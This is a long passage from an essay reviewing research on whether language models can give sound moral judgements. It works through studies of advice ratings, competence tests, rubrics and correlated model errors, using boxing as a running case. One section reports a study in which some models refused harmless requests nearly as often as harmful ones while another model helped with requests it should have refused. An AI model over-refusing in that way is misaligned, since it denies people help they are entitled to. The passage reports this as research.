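The models did far better when the researchers told them what to consider. When the models rated nouns on 14 dimensions, including emotion, social life and morality, the best one's average correlation with people's ratings rose to about 0.76, against a human ceiling of about 0.89. Larger models gave more human-like ratings but were no better than smaller ones at listing properties. Chlapanis and colleagues conclude that models have much of the relevant information but do not use it as people do unless asked.

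This could matter for moral advice. A mother who asks whether a trainer treated her son badly is unlikely to tell the model to consider how the boy felt. If the model has learned a lot about humiliation but tends not to mention it, its answer may omit something morally relevant that it could have described if asked. However, answering such a question is very different from listing associations for single words, and the mother's account would probably mention feelings. The models' lists also resembled one another more than they resembled people's lists. Asking several models may therefore add little, because they may all omit the same thing.

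### Talk that nobody writes down

In 1996 the physicist Joe Weber published a paper that claimed to link gravitational waves he had reported years earlier with bursts of gamma rays. When Collins asked physicists in the field about it, he found that he was the only person who had read it. They had stopped taking Weber seriously. Nothing in the paper showed this, and in 2015 it still passed the software that screens submissions to a major online archive of physics papers. Collins calls the ability to judge fellow experts in this way "domain-specific discrimination". When he drifted away from the field, he missed this ability most, because he could catch up on the physics with a few emails but couldn't learn from them which of the new people to believe.

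In *Large language models and scientific discourse*, Collins and Thorne (2026) use this case to make an argument about AI. They say that scientists decide what to ignore largely through unspoken knowledge picked up in conversation, mostly within closed groups of experts. Language models learn from what people write and cannot currently take part in such conversations, so their grasp of a subject is least secure while experts are still making up their minds.

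Moral views often begin in conversation too. In the mid-1970s, women at Cornell University who had been comparing their experiences at work settled on the phrase "sexual harassment" for something that had no agreed name. The training data of a model trained on everything in print the year before would have included little that described the wrong as those women understood it. Most people outside such conversations would have missed it as well, but they could have joined in. Collins has also suggested that young people keep volunteering for wars partly because soldiers seldom talk about the worst of the front line to anyone who was not there.

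In a boxing gym, the regulars ignore a fighter who complains about every trainer he has. But when someone who hasn't complained in ten years says a session went too far, they act. A model that read only the two complaints would have no reason to treat them differently.

Collins and Thorne's other evidence concerns the Monty Hall problem, a puzzle based on a game show. A contestant picks one of three doors, hoping for a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal a goat and offers a switch, which the contestant should accept. In 2023 ChatGPT failed a trick version of the puzzle, but language models were solving it a year or so later. Collins and Thorne say this happened because people had written about the trick or developers had corrected the models by hand, not because the models had become better at reasoning. When they invented a new variation, the models' answers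 again differed starkly from people's. They call one cause "overshadowing": a standard answer dominates the written record so heavily that a model repeats it even when a small change has made it nonsensical. For example, if the doors were made of glass, switching would make no sense because the contestant could see the car and pick it at the start.

Their explanation is plausible for a famous puzzle, but it doesn't account well for programming, where models also learn from whether their own code works. Overshadowing is still a serious worry for moral questions. People have written about boxing and consent so often that a model might give the standard answer about adults choosing their own risks even when the question mentions that the fighter is sixteen.

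Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that models can have tacit knowledge in the philosopher Martin Davies's sense, in which unstated rules guide what a system does. In an experiment she discusses, researchers altered a model's internal representation of the Eiffel Tower to place it in Berlin. The model then generated text in which people walking to the tower would pass the Brandenburg Gate, which suggests that the change affected more than one memorised sentence. But Collins is concerned with knowledge that people gain by belonging to a group, and a model could have plenty of tacit knowledge in Davies's sense without knowing which physicists their colleagues had stopped listening to.

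### Sounding like an insider and judging well

Sounding like a physicist is decent evidence that someone understands detectors, because physicists are usually right about them. In ethics, sounding like an insider is much weaker evidence of understanding. When John Newton was a slave captain, he would have passed any test of whether he talked like one, yet he misjudged the trade. An imitation game rewards players for reproducing a group's mistakes as well as its knowledge. If boxers despise a man who quits to save his eyesight, a model has to express the same contempt to pass as one of them.

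Fluency is more useful for the part of a moral judgement that depends on what a practice means to the people in it. MacIntyre allowed that someone might learn to judge portraits by studying what painters teach, and Collins's results suggest that conversation can teach an outsider a great deal. An interactional expert on boxing could explain why a title is worth a broken hand to a fighter. She would still have to decide whether he is right, and talking to more fighters might not help. Becoming fluent in the language of neurologists, or of the women who nurse retired boxers, might help more. Collins needed decades to learn the language of one community, whereas a model may have a shallower fluency in hundreds, which could be an advantage in weighing one group's interests against another's.

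People who ask a model for advice often cannot tell how much understanding lies behind its fluent answers. In Collins's second test, the social scientists who did not know his work gave every group between 17 and 20 points, so the real specialists looked no better to them than the social scientists did. Someone who knows little about boxing would have the same difficulty judging a chatbot's confident explanation of the sport.

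Boxers could test a model's fluency by questioning both it and a retired fighter over text, then trying to tell them apart. If they couldn't, the model would have learned from text to talk about boxing as fighters do. To test whether it also judged the sport well, someone would have to change a morally relevant feature of a case, such as whether the fighter had seen his own brain scan, and check that the model's verdict changed when it should.

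## How the moral judgements of AI systems have been tested

Many published tests ask people to rate a model's moral advice, usually against advice from a human. Others try to find out what the model's judgements depend on, though few tests change one morally relevant feature of a case and check whether the verdict changes with it. Either kind of test bears on the argument from acquaintance only if a model would score worse for overlooking something that a person with first-hand familiarity would have noticed.

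### Ratings of advice

In an early test, American adults who did not know the source rated GPT-4's explanations of why acts were wrong above university students' on almost every measure of quality (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024, *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*).

In 2025 Danica Dillion and colleagues compared advice from a later model, GPT-4o, with advice from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' dilemmas in the New York Times column The Ethicist. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) report in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* that people rated the model's advice above both Appiah's and that of a representative sample of humans on qualities such as trustworthiness and correctness. However, some of the columns may have appeared before GPT-4o's training data ended, so that data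 could have included Appiah's replies.

Meincke and colleagues at the Wharton business school avoided this problem by choosing 20 dilemmas that the column published after GPT-4 came out in March 2023. They also showed GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies as a style guide, so that raters would not simply be choosing between writing styles. Dillion's raters were members of the public. The Wharton group also invited 13 academics, four pastors and a rabbi, all with experience of ethical decisions, and 17 of these 18 responded. The other raters were 69 business students and 100 people recruited online. None of the raters knew which answers came from the AI.

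Some raters scored single answers for usefulness from 1 to 7. GPT-4 averaged 0.11 points more than Appiah, but the margin of error ran from 0.26 points below him to 0.48 above, so the two were not detectably different. Other raters saw both answers and picked the more useful one. Overall, they picked GPT-4's 57% of the time. People recruited online picked it 59.6% of the time, the experts 55.5% and the business students 51.3%. Only the online group's preference was statistically distinguishable from an even split. Just 11 experts made this comparison, so their figure is very uncertain.

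A second experiment with 642 people recruited online measured how much the source of advice matters to them. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three conditions.

| What people saw | How often they preferred AI |
|---|---|
| The dilemma only | 27.4% |
| Both answers, with their sources | 46.8% |
| Both answers, without their sources | 53.7% |

The large rise from the first row to the second suggests that seeing the advice overcame much of people's reluctance to ask a machine. But the first group said whom they would rather ask, while the others said which advice was more useful, so the different questions may explain part of the rise. The second and third rows can be compared more directly, because people answered the same question about the same advice. The share who found the AI's advice more useful was about seven percentage points lower when people were told the source.

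In four of the 20 dilemmas, people chose the AI less often after seeing its advice. These dilemmas, one of which was about moving other people's unattended things on a beach, were less emotional than the rest. In each of the four, Appiah had told the reader plainly what to do, while GPT-4 had been more abstract.

Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, also tested whether people can tell a machine's moral reasoning from a person's. They took 60 scenarios from earlier psychological research. Some had no moral content, such as whether to wait for a promotion before buying a computer. Others were impersonal dilemmas, such as whether to divert a runaway boxcar, or personal ones, such as whether to push a man off a bridge to stop it. Thirty people and two versions of GPT-3.5 answered yes or no to each scenario and gave a short justification. Then 230 new participants guessed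 whether a person or a machine had written each answer, earning a small bonus when they were right, and said whether they agreed with it.

Participants guessed correctly 64% of the time when the older version's answers were mixed with people's, and 71% of the time with the newer version's. When the researchers had a model shorten the older version's answers and add spelling mistakes, accuracy on the personal dilemmas fell below 60%. Participants tended to agree more with people on the scenarios without moral content and more with the models on the personal dilemmas, although the tendency to agree with the models was statistically clear only for the newer version.

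Participants also agreed less with answers they believed came from an AI, regardless of who wrote them. Garcia and colleagues call this an anti-AI bias. But participants both guessed the source and reported their agreement, so some may have guessed "AI" because they disliked the answer. The Wharton experiment is stronger evidence of a bias because the researchers decided who saw the sources.

The models in these studies, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, were several generations out of date when the two 2026 papers appeared. Garcia and colleagues warn that both the rate of detection and the preference for the models' answers may be different now.

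### Why a high rating is not expertise

Ratings can reveal a lack of acquaintance only if at least one adviser is acquainted with the matter and the raters can recognise what that acquaintance contributes. The comparisons with The Ethicist do not ensure either condition. Appiah usually knows about a reader's marriage or workplace only from the reader's letter, and GPT-4 has only the same letter.

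Suppose a woman writes to Appiah's column to ask whether she should tell her brother, a fighter, that his trainer is hiding his brain scan from him. A retired fighter might ask whether the brother already suspects the truth and would rather not hear it before his next bout. If neither Appiah's answer nor GPT-4's mentions this possibility, a rater with no experience of the sport probably won't notice the omission, and both answers may get high marks. The test would be much more informative if it included some retired fighters as advisers and others as raters.

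Garcia's participants often recognised the AI, but the clues the researchers identified were mostly stylistic. Participants took longer answers without spelling mistakes, and words such as "additionally", as signs of AI. They also associated talk of saving lives with AI, although the models were no more inclined than people to sacrifice one person for several. These clues have little to do with whether the writer knew the subject at first hand. A possible exception is the word "I", which participants took as a sign of a human author and which people did use more often than the models.

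Because of the credentials problem, raters cannot simply check the advice against the right answer, so other qualities are likely to influence their ratings. The Wharton raters judged usefulness, and Meincke and colleagues acknowledge that their ratings combine the substance of the advice with how well it was expressed. A reader might find advice useful because it is clear or consoling, or because it permits what she already wanted to do. A high rating therefore shows that people like the advice and might follow it, but not that it gives them more reason to revise their own views.

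The ratings still make it unlikely that GPT-4's advice was obviously bad. Academics and clergy rated it about as highly as the columnist's, and they would probably have noticed if it had been callous or had misread the letters.

### Performance and competence

In February 2026 Julia Haas and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and several universities, argued in *Nature* that AI systems should show moral competence as well as moral performance. Moral performance is giving morally appropriate answers, and moral competence is giving them because of the considerations that make them appropriate. One model might say that a boy with concussion should not spar because it has taken account of the danger to his brain. Another might say so because its training text contained many similar questions with the same answer. Both models perform equally well on this question, but if the boy's doctors had cleared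 him months ago, the second might still say that he should not spar.

The paper, co-written by the philosopher Joshua May, argues that proof of competence is likely to be the best evidence that a model will perform reliably at scale. May's university in Alabama, UAB, gives organ allocation as an example of a decision where competence would matter. Nobody can test every combination of patients in advance, so a hospital would need some reason to expect good decisions about the untested ones.

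Haas and colleagues describe three obstacles to testing for moral competence. First, a model may imitate moral reasoning without understanding it (the facsimile problem). Second, a moral decision depends on many considerations, some of them not moral, whose importance varies with the context. Third, people around the world disagree about morality, so a system that they all use cannot simply copy one community's standards. Haas and colleagues recommend combining adversarial tests, which try to make an imitation fail, with confirmatory tests, which look for signs of competence.

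*Moral evaluations*, a set of Stanford lecture notes, describes a pair of cases that might reveal whether a model only imitates moral competence. A man and his wife want a child, but he does not know that he is infertile. In one version, the man's father offers to help, insists on having sex with the wife and asks her to hide it from her husband. In the other, the father donates sperm through a licensed clinic after everyone has been told and has agreed. In both versions, the child's genetic father is the man who will be called its grandfather. A model that merely associated this arrangement with incest might condemn both. A competent model should identify the pressure and deception in the first version as wrong. Any concerns it raises about the second, such as what to tell the child, should be different.

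The notes make a similar comparison with chess, where moving one pawn can change the right move even though the position looks almost the same. They also show a picture of Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with his hoof. A psychologist found that Hans was reacting to small, unconscious movements by his questioners, and that he failed when they did not know the answer.

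Tests of this sort could reveal more about acquaintance than ratings do. If nobody can recognise degradation without having encountered it, a text-trained model should do badly when a case is degrading but lacks the usual words for it, or contains those words but is not degrading. If a model did well on many new pairs of such cases, that would be evidence against the claim that recognising degradation requires acquaintance with it. However, the pairs can include only differences that their writer has noticed and can put into words.

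### Identifying the relevant features

Much of the recent work on competence comes from Seth Lazar's research group. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026) divides moral judgement into tasks that can be compared separately. People and six language models read short cases, listed the morally relevant features, gave them weights totalling 100, explained why each feature mattered, and reached a conclusion. They also said what further information they would want.

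In the first experiment, the researchers used 12 published cases. They recruited 22 ordinary people to answer them and kept the best response to each case. Then 590 other people compared pairs of responses without being told who had written them. To turn these choices into scores, the researchers used the Bradley–Terry model, in which each respondent *i* has a strength β*ᵢ* and

P(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β*ᵢ* − β*ⱼ*))

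The ordinary people's responses were the baseline, with their strength set at 0. GPT-4o scored 0.33 for identifying relevant features, so its response would beat the human one about 58% of the time.

The second experiment used 12 new cases based on unpublished stories, so the models could not have seen them in training. The researchers had GPT-4o remove morally loaded language from the stories, so that readers would have to pick out the important features from less important ones. They also added responses from professional moral philosophers. The table shows the scores for identifying relevant features, converted into percentages.

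| Model | Chance of beating the ordinary person's response, published cases | Same, new cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No clear difference |
| GPT-o1 | 56% | No clear difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No clear difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | No clear difference | No clear difference |

On the new cases, the models did about as well as people at explaining why features mattered and at reaching a conclusion. Kilov and colleagues conclude that ordinary test cases make models look better than they are, because the wording indicates which features matter.

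This fits the idea that models reason well but are bad at noticing what matters in a case, though the evidence is limited. The new cases differed from the old ones in other ways, and different people wrote and judged the responses, so the change in wording may not explain the whole decline. Each experiment had only 12 cases. The researchers also compared each model's first response with the best of several human responses.

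The decline is hard to attribute to a lack of acquaintance in particular. None of the six models had lived through a family quarrel or a bad week at work, yet only three did worse than people on the new cases. A defender of acquaintance could reply that the other three made up for the lack in some way, but this would mean that a model without acquaintance can do no worse than people, at least in cases like these.

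The philosophers did no better than ordinary people on any of the tasks. They may have had no advantage, which would fit Schwitzgebel and Cushman's finding that the order in which cases are presented affects philosophers as much as other people. Or the raters, who were not philosophers, may have been unable to recognise the advantage. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. On average, about 73% of raters sided with the majority in each comparison. Choosing at random would have produced a little over 60% in groups of that size, so the raters often disagreed about which response was better.

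Lazar has since described a much larger study of how well models notice morally relevant features. His group generated over 4,000 cases, covering a range of moral concerns and settings from private relationships to public life, and kept 1,000 that passed checks by software and people. Models listed the relevant features of each case, then listed them again after the researchers added distractions, such as irrelevant detail or an unrelated chat transcript. The two lists largely agreed for capable models, but the distractions badly disrupted the lists from a very small one. Lazar reports that models now identify relevant features in written cases better than people do, including philosophers. He adds that the test may be too easy to separate good models from better ones.

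The second result seems to reverse the first, and newer models may well be better at ignoring distractions. But comparing a model's two lists measures whether it notices the same things each time, and a model can consistently miss something important. Suppose a case mentions that a boy's sparring partner is his older brother, which might make it harder for the boy to stop. A model that left this out of both lists would not score any lower. If a lack of acquaintance makes models overlook the same things every time, this comparison cannot detect it.

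### Marking moral reasoning against a rubric

A rubric written by experts can catch such an omission if the experts thought of the missing feature. *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) aims to evaluate how models reason about moral questions as well as what they conclude. Handoko, Siegel and Lee (2026), in a post on Scale AI's website that is also titled *MoReBench*, contrast this aim with tests in subjects that have objectively correct answers. According to Lazar, the test contains 1,000 cases, and philosophers wrote a list of criteria for each one and gave the more important criteria more weight. A model analyses the case, and its score depends on which criteria its analysis meets. A rubric for the boxing case might give more points for mentioning the danger of a second blow than for mentioning the gym's reputation.

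The best models scored about 60–70%. Lazar doubts that this shows weak reasoning, because nobody knows what a good human would score. The models were asked to analyse cases, not to write rubrics as the philosophers were, so a thoughtful person answering the models' question might also leave out a third of what a philosopher would put in a rubric.

Lazar and Menghang Zhu therefore gave models the same instructions the philosophers had received. The models' rubrics scored as high as 89% against the philosophers' rubrics under MoReBench's own scoring method. Models' analyses also scored higher when the researchers graded them with rubrics written by models. Lazar thinks this was because those rubrics contained fewer ambiguous criteria, and he reports that models' scores improved significantly when the researchers removed ambiguities from the human rubrics. Another team, RIET Lab, tested 12 models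 on its own small benchmark and likewise attributes a large share of the low scores to the required format and its framing of the task.

The reanalysis shows convincingly that the 60–70% figure does not measure how far models fall short of experts. It is weaker evidence that models reason as well as experts, since a model can list the right considerations without basing its verdict on them. Models may also score well on rubrics written by other models partly because both leave out the same considerations. In the study of abstract words by Chlapanis and colleagues, the models' lists resembled one another more than they resembled people's.

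A rubric's value as a test of acquaintance is limited by its author's knowledge. A philosopher who knows boxing only from reading will write criteria that a model can meet with what it has learned from text. If retired fighters and their wives also wrote rubrics for the same cases, researchers could see whether models missed more of those criteria than of the philosophers'. A panel could then judge whether the extra criteria mattered.

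### Video, unjust rules and coherence

Models get less help from video than from a written case, because a camera records many details that have no moral importance. Lazar's group selected 190 first-person clips and labelled each with the relevant features, the reasons for action those features might provide, and a sensible course of action. An earlier test with similar material used multiple-choice questions, but the group found that many of the scenes allowed more than one reasonable answer. So they preferred to have models write their own analyses and to assess whether these were sensible and grounded in the clip.

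People have not taken this test, so a low score might only mean that the clips are hard to interpret. Lazar says he can't yet make definitive claims about how well models reason about what they see. The design is a promising way to study acquaintance, because watching a scene is closer to perceiving it than reading about it is. Researchers could use it to separate perception from participation by showing the same clip of a boxing gym to a model, to boxers and to people who have never boxed. If the boxers noticed things that both the model and the other people missed, the difference would probably be due to experience of boxing. If only the model missed them, its problem would be more general than a lack of boxing experience.

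Another of the group's studies concerns what models are willing to do. Lazar distinguishes analytical competence, which is recognising and understanding reasons, from practical competence, which is acting on them. He and two colleagues collected realistic situations in which a model could, without doing harm, help someone get round a rule that is unjust, absurd or imposed without proper authority. They also included requests that a model should refuse.

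OpenAI's GPT models refused nearly as often in the harmless situations as in the harmful ones. Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, distinguished between the two just as poorly, but it erred by helping with many requests that it should have refused. Claude and Gemini distinguished between them better, though every model defended bad rules too readily. Lazar blames the later stages of training, in which developers teach a model to follow rules of its own.

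The difference between Claude and GPT is much more likely to come from how their developers trained them than from acquaintance. A defender of acquaintance might say that anyone who had spent a day being sent from one office to another would be less devoted to pointless rules, but Claude has no more experience of that than GPT does. The study therefore shows that a model can judge badly for reasons unrelated to acquaintance, so poor results alone do not support the argument from acquaintance.

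The group has also tested whether models' preferences fit together. The researchers began with 100 statements about outcomes and wrote seven versions of each, with more and more of whatever made the outcome good. A simple example would be a treatment that saves one fighter's sight, then two fighters' sight, and so on. A model had to choose between each version and each of 30 other statements. It made every choice 20 times, with the order reversed for half of them, which comes to 420,000 choices per model. If *w*(*A*ₖ, *B*) is how often the model prefers version *k* to another statement *B*, a coherent model should satisfy

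*w*(*A*₁, *B*) ≤ *w*(*A*₂, *B*) ≤ … ≤ *w*(*A*₇, *B*)

A model's preference for the treatment should never weaken just because the treatment saves more people. When models compared the versions directly, they put them in the expected order about 97% of the time. They were less consistent when comparing the versions with other statements. The best models scored between 70% and 80%, while a model trained only to predict text scored 10%. Lazar treats a higher score as better but also describes the score as the percentage of cases that broke the rule, so it is unclear exactly what these figures mean.

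Models seemed more coherent on subjects close to those their developers had trained them on. Lazar suspects that training gives a model a settled character that does not extend to unfamiliar subjects, but he hasn't yet tested this. If he is right, users should be most careful with questions that developers are unlikely to have thought about, which probably include many about small or unusual practices.

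Moral expertise requires more than coherence. An incoherent adviser is unreliable, because its reasons in one case cannot be used to predict its judgement in a similar one, but coherent judgements can still be consistently wrong. For example, a slave ship's captain could have ranked every voyage by profit without contradicting himself.

### Reasonable answers in place of correct ones

Most tests still compare a model's verdicts with a reference standard. In the survey by Snoswell and colleagues, 52 of the 69 papers did this, while only ten considered whether a verdict was reasonable. The standard was often the view of people recruited online. Kilov and colleagues compare this with testing a system's mathematics by asking it to predict what most people would answer, where a perfect score would require reproducing their mistakes.

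Snoswell and colleagues raise the deeper objection that informed and fair-minded people disagree about most complicated moral questions, so there is usually no agreed answer to put in a test's answer key. Taking a vote does not always help, because a group's majority views can contradict one another even when each member is consistent.

| Judge | Do fighters understand the risks? | Is that understanding enough? | Is boxing acceptable? |
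|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Yes | No | No |
| Third | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority accepts both conditions but rejects the conclusion that follows from them. A developer who wanted a model to match the majority would have to choose between accepting the conditions and rejecting the conclusion.

Snoswell and colleagues propose testing instead whether a model is reasonable, as people expect one another to be in a society with many moral outlooks. They draw on the political philosopher John Rawls, who thought that people who disagree deeply can still cooperate on fair terms. A reasonable model would reach verdicts within an acceptable range, support them with adequate reasons, treat similar cases alike and make understandable mistakes. People could predict how it would respond to new considerations and could argue with it. But its stated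 reasons would have to be the ones that produced its verdicts, and none of the 69 papers checked this.

For contested questions, this seems a better standard than agreement with a crowd. It would not penalise a model for supporting a ban on boxing or for opposing one. But someone must still decide which verdicts are acceptable, and an English panel in 1750 might have accepted a defence of the slave trade.

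Being reasonable is also a lower standard than being an expert. Lazar considers a strict libertarian's view, that morality requires little more than leaving other people alone, unattractive but reasonable. Two reasonable advisers can give opposite advice on boxing, and the test gives no reason to put more weight on either one's advice than on a reasonable neighbour's. A model could pass with no more information than the neighbour has about what boxing does to people, so passing could not show that it had made up for a lack of acquaintance.

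### What a written case leaves out

The most serious limitation of nearly all these tests is that somebody decides what matters before the model begins. A vignette is a short written description of a situation, and its author chooses a few facts out of thousands. A vignette about sparring might mention a boy's headache, his age and his trainer's hurry, but probably not the colour of the ropes, and it cannot include anything its author failed to notice. Snoswell and colleagues estimate that this preparation does 99% of the work for the model. The figure is rhetorical, but almost all the papers they surveyed used prepared cases. By their count, only one gave models an unfiltered stream of information, and only five used anything other than text.

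Adding irrelevant detail makes the boy's headache harder for the model to find, but the text still mentions it. In a real gym, nobody may have said that he has a headache, and someone has to notice that he is squinting at the lights and that he laughed a moment too late at a joke. The model is also told to look for morally relevant features, whereas people in a gym usually have to realise for themselves that there is a moral question.

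Success on a vignette cannot show that a model would notice the same things in life, because a vignette does not test noticing, the step that the argument about moral perception makes important. The same is true of the philosophers and ordinary people who take these tests, but we have other evidence about what people notice, since we see them respond to one another every day.

The limitation matters less for a chatbot that gives advice, because the person asking supplies a description. Much of what she needs from the chatbot is the ability to judge from descriptions, which vignettes test directly, though her description may be less fair than a researcher's. The limitation matters more for a robot helping in a gym, which would get no description at all.

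A good adviser can partly make up for a poor description by asking questions. Only three of the 69 papers tested whether a model could tell that it needed more information. In the experiments by Kilov and colleagues, four of the six models were better than ordinary people at identifying what further information would be useful in the published cases. On the new cases, Gemini 1.5 Flash was still better than people at this, even though it was worse at identifying the features already in the description. Knowing what to ask may therefore depend on different abilities from noticing what is there. It may also be easier to learn from text, since lawyers, doctors and advice columnists have written down many of their questions.

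Snoswell and colleagues want researchers to use long recordings that haven't been trimmed to the important moment, along with the records that AI agents produce while they work. To test acquaintance in a similar way, researchers could record a boxing gym for several months and give the recordings to a model, to retired fighters and to people who had never boxed, without saying whether anything was wrong. Each would report anything that worried them. The researchers would then show every concern to all three groups, with the relevant part of the recording and anything learned since about the people in it. If the fighters had raised many concerns that the others accepted only at this second stage, their acquaintance with boxing would have contributed something that the model had not learned from text and the non-boxers had not seen in the recordings.

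## How much weight a model's moral judgement deserves

Until someone runs a study like that, people who ask a model about boxing have to decide for themselves how much weight to give its answer. They can judge the answer in parts, because a verdict on boxing depends on many smaller claims, and a model may be a good source on some of them but not others.

### Weight as odds

Suppose a woman thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, and a source then tells her that it is true. If the source is right 80% of the time on such claims, she should become 80% confident. If it is right 60% of the time, she should become 60% confident. The general rule is

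odds after = odds before × *r* / (1 − *r*)

where *r* is how often the source is right, assuming it is equally reliable whether the claim is true or false. A source with *r* = 0.8 multiplies the odds by 4, one with *r* = 0.6 multiplies them by 1.5, and one with *r* = 0.5 leaves them unchanged. The table applies the rule to people who start with different views and hear that the state should ban boxing. The reliabilities are illustrative, not measurements of any model.

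| Confidence in a ban beforehand | After a source that is right 60% of the time | After a source that is right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 80% |
| 20% | 27% | 50% |
| 10% | 14% | 31% |

If an ordinary neighbour is right about such things 60% of the time, a model counts as an expert only if its *r* is higher than that. The direction of a source's errors also matters. A cautious model might condemn 90% of wrong practices but also 60% of acceptable ones. Someone who starts undecided should then be only 60% confident that a practice is wrong if the model condemns it, but 80% confident that it is acceptable if the model approves it.

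We can measure a weather forecaster's *r* by comparing forecasts with the weather that follows. The credentials problem rules out such a simple check for moral claims. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik et al., 2026), people and models judged 500 short moral cases, and three leading models matched the human majority 88–89% of the time. But the paper treats the majority's view only as a point of comparison, "not as moral ground truth", so these figures don't measure the models' *r*.

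Success on easy cases is also weak evidence of success on hard ones. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compared people's and models' judgements of real dilemmas. The models came close to people's views where people largely agreed, but did not capture the range of opinion where people disagreed. A model could almost always be right about whether a trainer may steal from his fighters, yet do no better than chance on whether to ban the sport.

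### The boxing case, claim by claim

Acquaintance adds least to the claim about how often boxing damages brains. In *Plasma and MRI biomarkers capture neuronal damage in former professional boxers*, only one of nine former boxers reported ever having a concussion, which did not fit the number of knockouts on their records. Spectators also miss much of the damage. Nitin Sethi, a ringside physician in New York, told Boxing News in *The boxing culture needs to change* that the sudden injuries everybody talks about are only the visible part of the harm.

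Medical writing is a much better source, but a model can misuse it. In 1969, Roberts published a study of 224 randomly chosen retired British boxers. *Neurological Disorders and Clinical Progression in Boxers from the 20th Century* (Castellani, Kostelecky and colleagues, 2025) reports the proportions he found to have brain damage from boxing.

| Length of career | Aged 30–49 | Aged 50 or over |
|---|---|---|
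| Up to 5 years | 1% | 13% |
| 6–9 years | 14% | 17% |
| 10 years or more | 25% | 47% |

A model that quoted the 47% to a novice today would mislead him. A review covering 1931 to 2002 found that the average boxing career had fallen from 19 years to 5, and the average number of bouts from 336 to 13. Nobody has an equally good figure for current boxers, and Da Broi, Al Awadhi and colleagues (2023) say in *The spectrum of acute and chronic consequences of neurotrauma* that the real extent of the problem is still poorly known.

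A model could also be too reassuring. *Advanced magnetic resonance imaging and neuropsychological assessment for detecting brain injury* followed 30 university amateur boxers and found no significant changes in their brain scans. But only ten provided the follow-up data, and one of those who dropped out had bleeding around the brain that needed surgery. A careful reader or a user who opens the study can catch this without ever having boxed. The model's claims about rates can therefore carry a good deal of weight if somebody checks the important ones.

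Whether a particular young fighter freely consents is a very different kind of claim, and judging it depends heavily on acquaintance with the fighter himself. Suppose he is eighteen and about to turn professional. The World Medical Association's *Statement on Boxing* (1983, last revised in 2017) recommends that boxers receive written information about the risks and that no children box. A model can easily prompt the user for both facts. But its input won't include the fact that his trainer is also his landlord, or that he told his sister last week he wanted to stop, unless someone mentions it, and the person typing may be the trainer. The model's most likely mistake is to treat a signed form as free consent.

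Boxing can also damage the ability to consent. Castellani and colleagues mention a man of about thirty who kept fighting in promoted bouts after doctors had institutionalized him for dementia. A model trained on writing about consent can produce an excellent list of questions to ask the eighteen-year-old. Its judgement that he is free to refuse deserves almost no weight, though his sister's judgement on this may deserve a lot.

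Acquaintance with boxing matters most for the claim about what the sport gives its members. Memoirs and interviews convey much of this, and Collins's results suggest that an outsider can learn to discuss it well. But the men who got least out of boxing rarely write about it. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* also found that models rely on a narrower set of values than people do. A model's answer might include discipline and self-respect, which many fighters do learn from boxing, but leave out the man who went to the gym because it was warm and nobody there asked about his family. The model's general account deserves moderate weight, and would deserve more if different kinds of fighters read it and recognised themselves.

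An injured man often knows best how bad a lasting injury is to live with, but some badly damaged boxers lose insight into their own condition. One of Roberts's subjects forgot almost everything he was told and relied entirely on his wife, who probably knew things about the injury that he could not have reported. BoxingScene's *The disturbing truth about brain damage and boxing* reports that the inquest into the death of the former world champion Ricky Hatton heard evidence of brain damage in March 2026. His former partner described his memory loss and his need for help with planning his calendar, and a reader can learn a good deal about the injury from a written detail like the calendar.

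Most medical case reports contain less about what the injured person's life is like. Castellani and colleagues collected 243 published cases and counted signs such as slurred speech (49%) and memory loss (36%). A model that relied on such reports might be able to describe how an injured boxer walks but not what his evenings are like. It might also predict dementia for every injured boxer, though only 17% of the cases included it. Roberts thought most of the affected men stayed about the same after they retired. The model deserves more weight when it repeats what families have described than when it produces its own estimate of how bad such a life is.

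Whether boxing should be banned depends on all these claims and on how to weigh them. The World Medical Association (WMA) calls for a ban because boxers deliberately aim to injure each other, chiefly by hitting the head, and because regulation has not protected them well enough. Doctors have authority on the injuries, but not on how much risk adults may take. The WMA also notes that people hold unsupervised fights in many parts of the world, which an opponent of a ban could cite as a reason to keep the sport legal and regulated. A model can lay out this disagreement fairly, but when it picks a side, it might treat doctors' agreement about the danger as agreement about the ban.

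Mistakes also accumulate. If an argument for a ban needs four supporting claims, and a model has an independent 80% chance of being right about each, it will be right about all four only about 41% of the time. The verdict could still be correct for some other reason. But nobody has shown that a model's *r* for such verdicts is higher than a thoughtful neighbour's, so the verdict alone should carry little weight.

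### When several models agree

Someone who doubts one model's verdict might ask two other models. If three sources were independent, and each was right 80% of the time, their agreement on a ban would be strong evidence for it. A person who began undecided should then give odds of 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1 that a ban is right, or more than 98%. If the second and third sources only repeated the first, the odds would stay at 4 to 1.

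Models are closer to the second situation. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined multiple-choice questions with known answers. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. The answers of the three best models may therefore be less independent than someone consulting them expects.

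*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. Three sources whose errors have a correlation of 0.78 are worth 3/(1 + 2 × 0.78), or about 1.2, independent sources by the formula for correlated reports. The correlation may be different for moral questions, and nobody can calculate it without knowing which verdicts are wrong.

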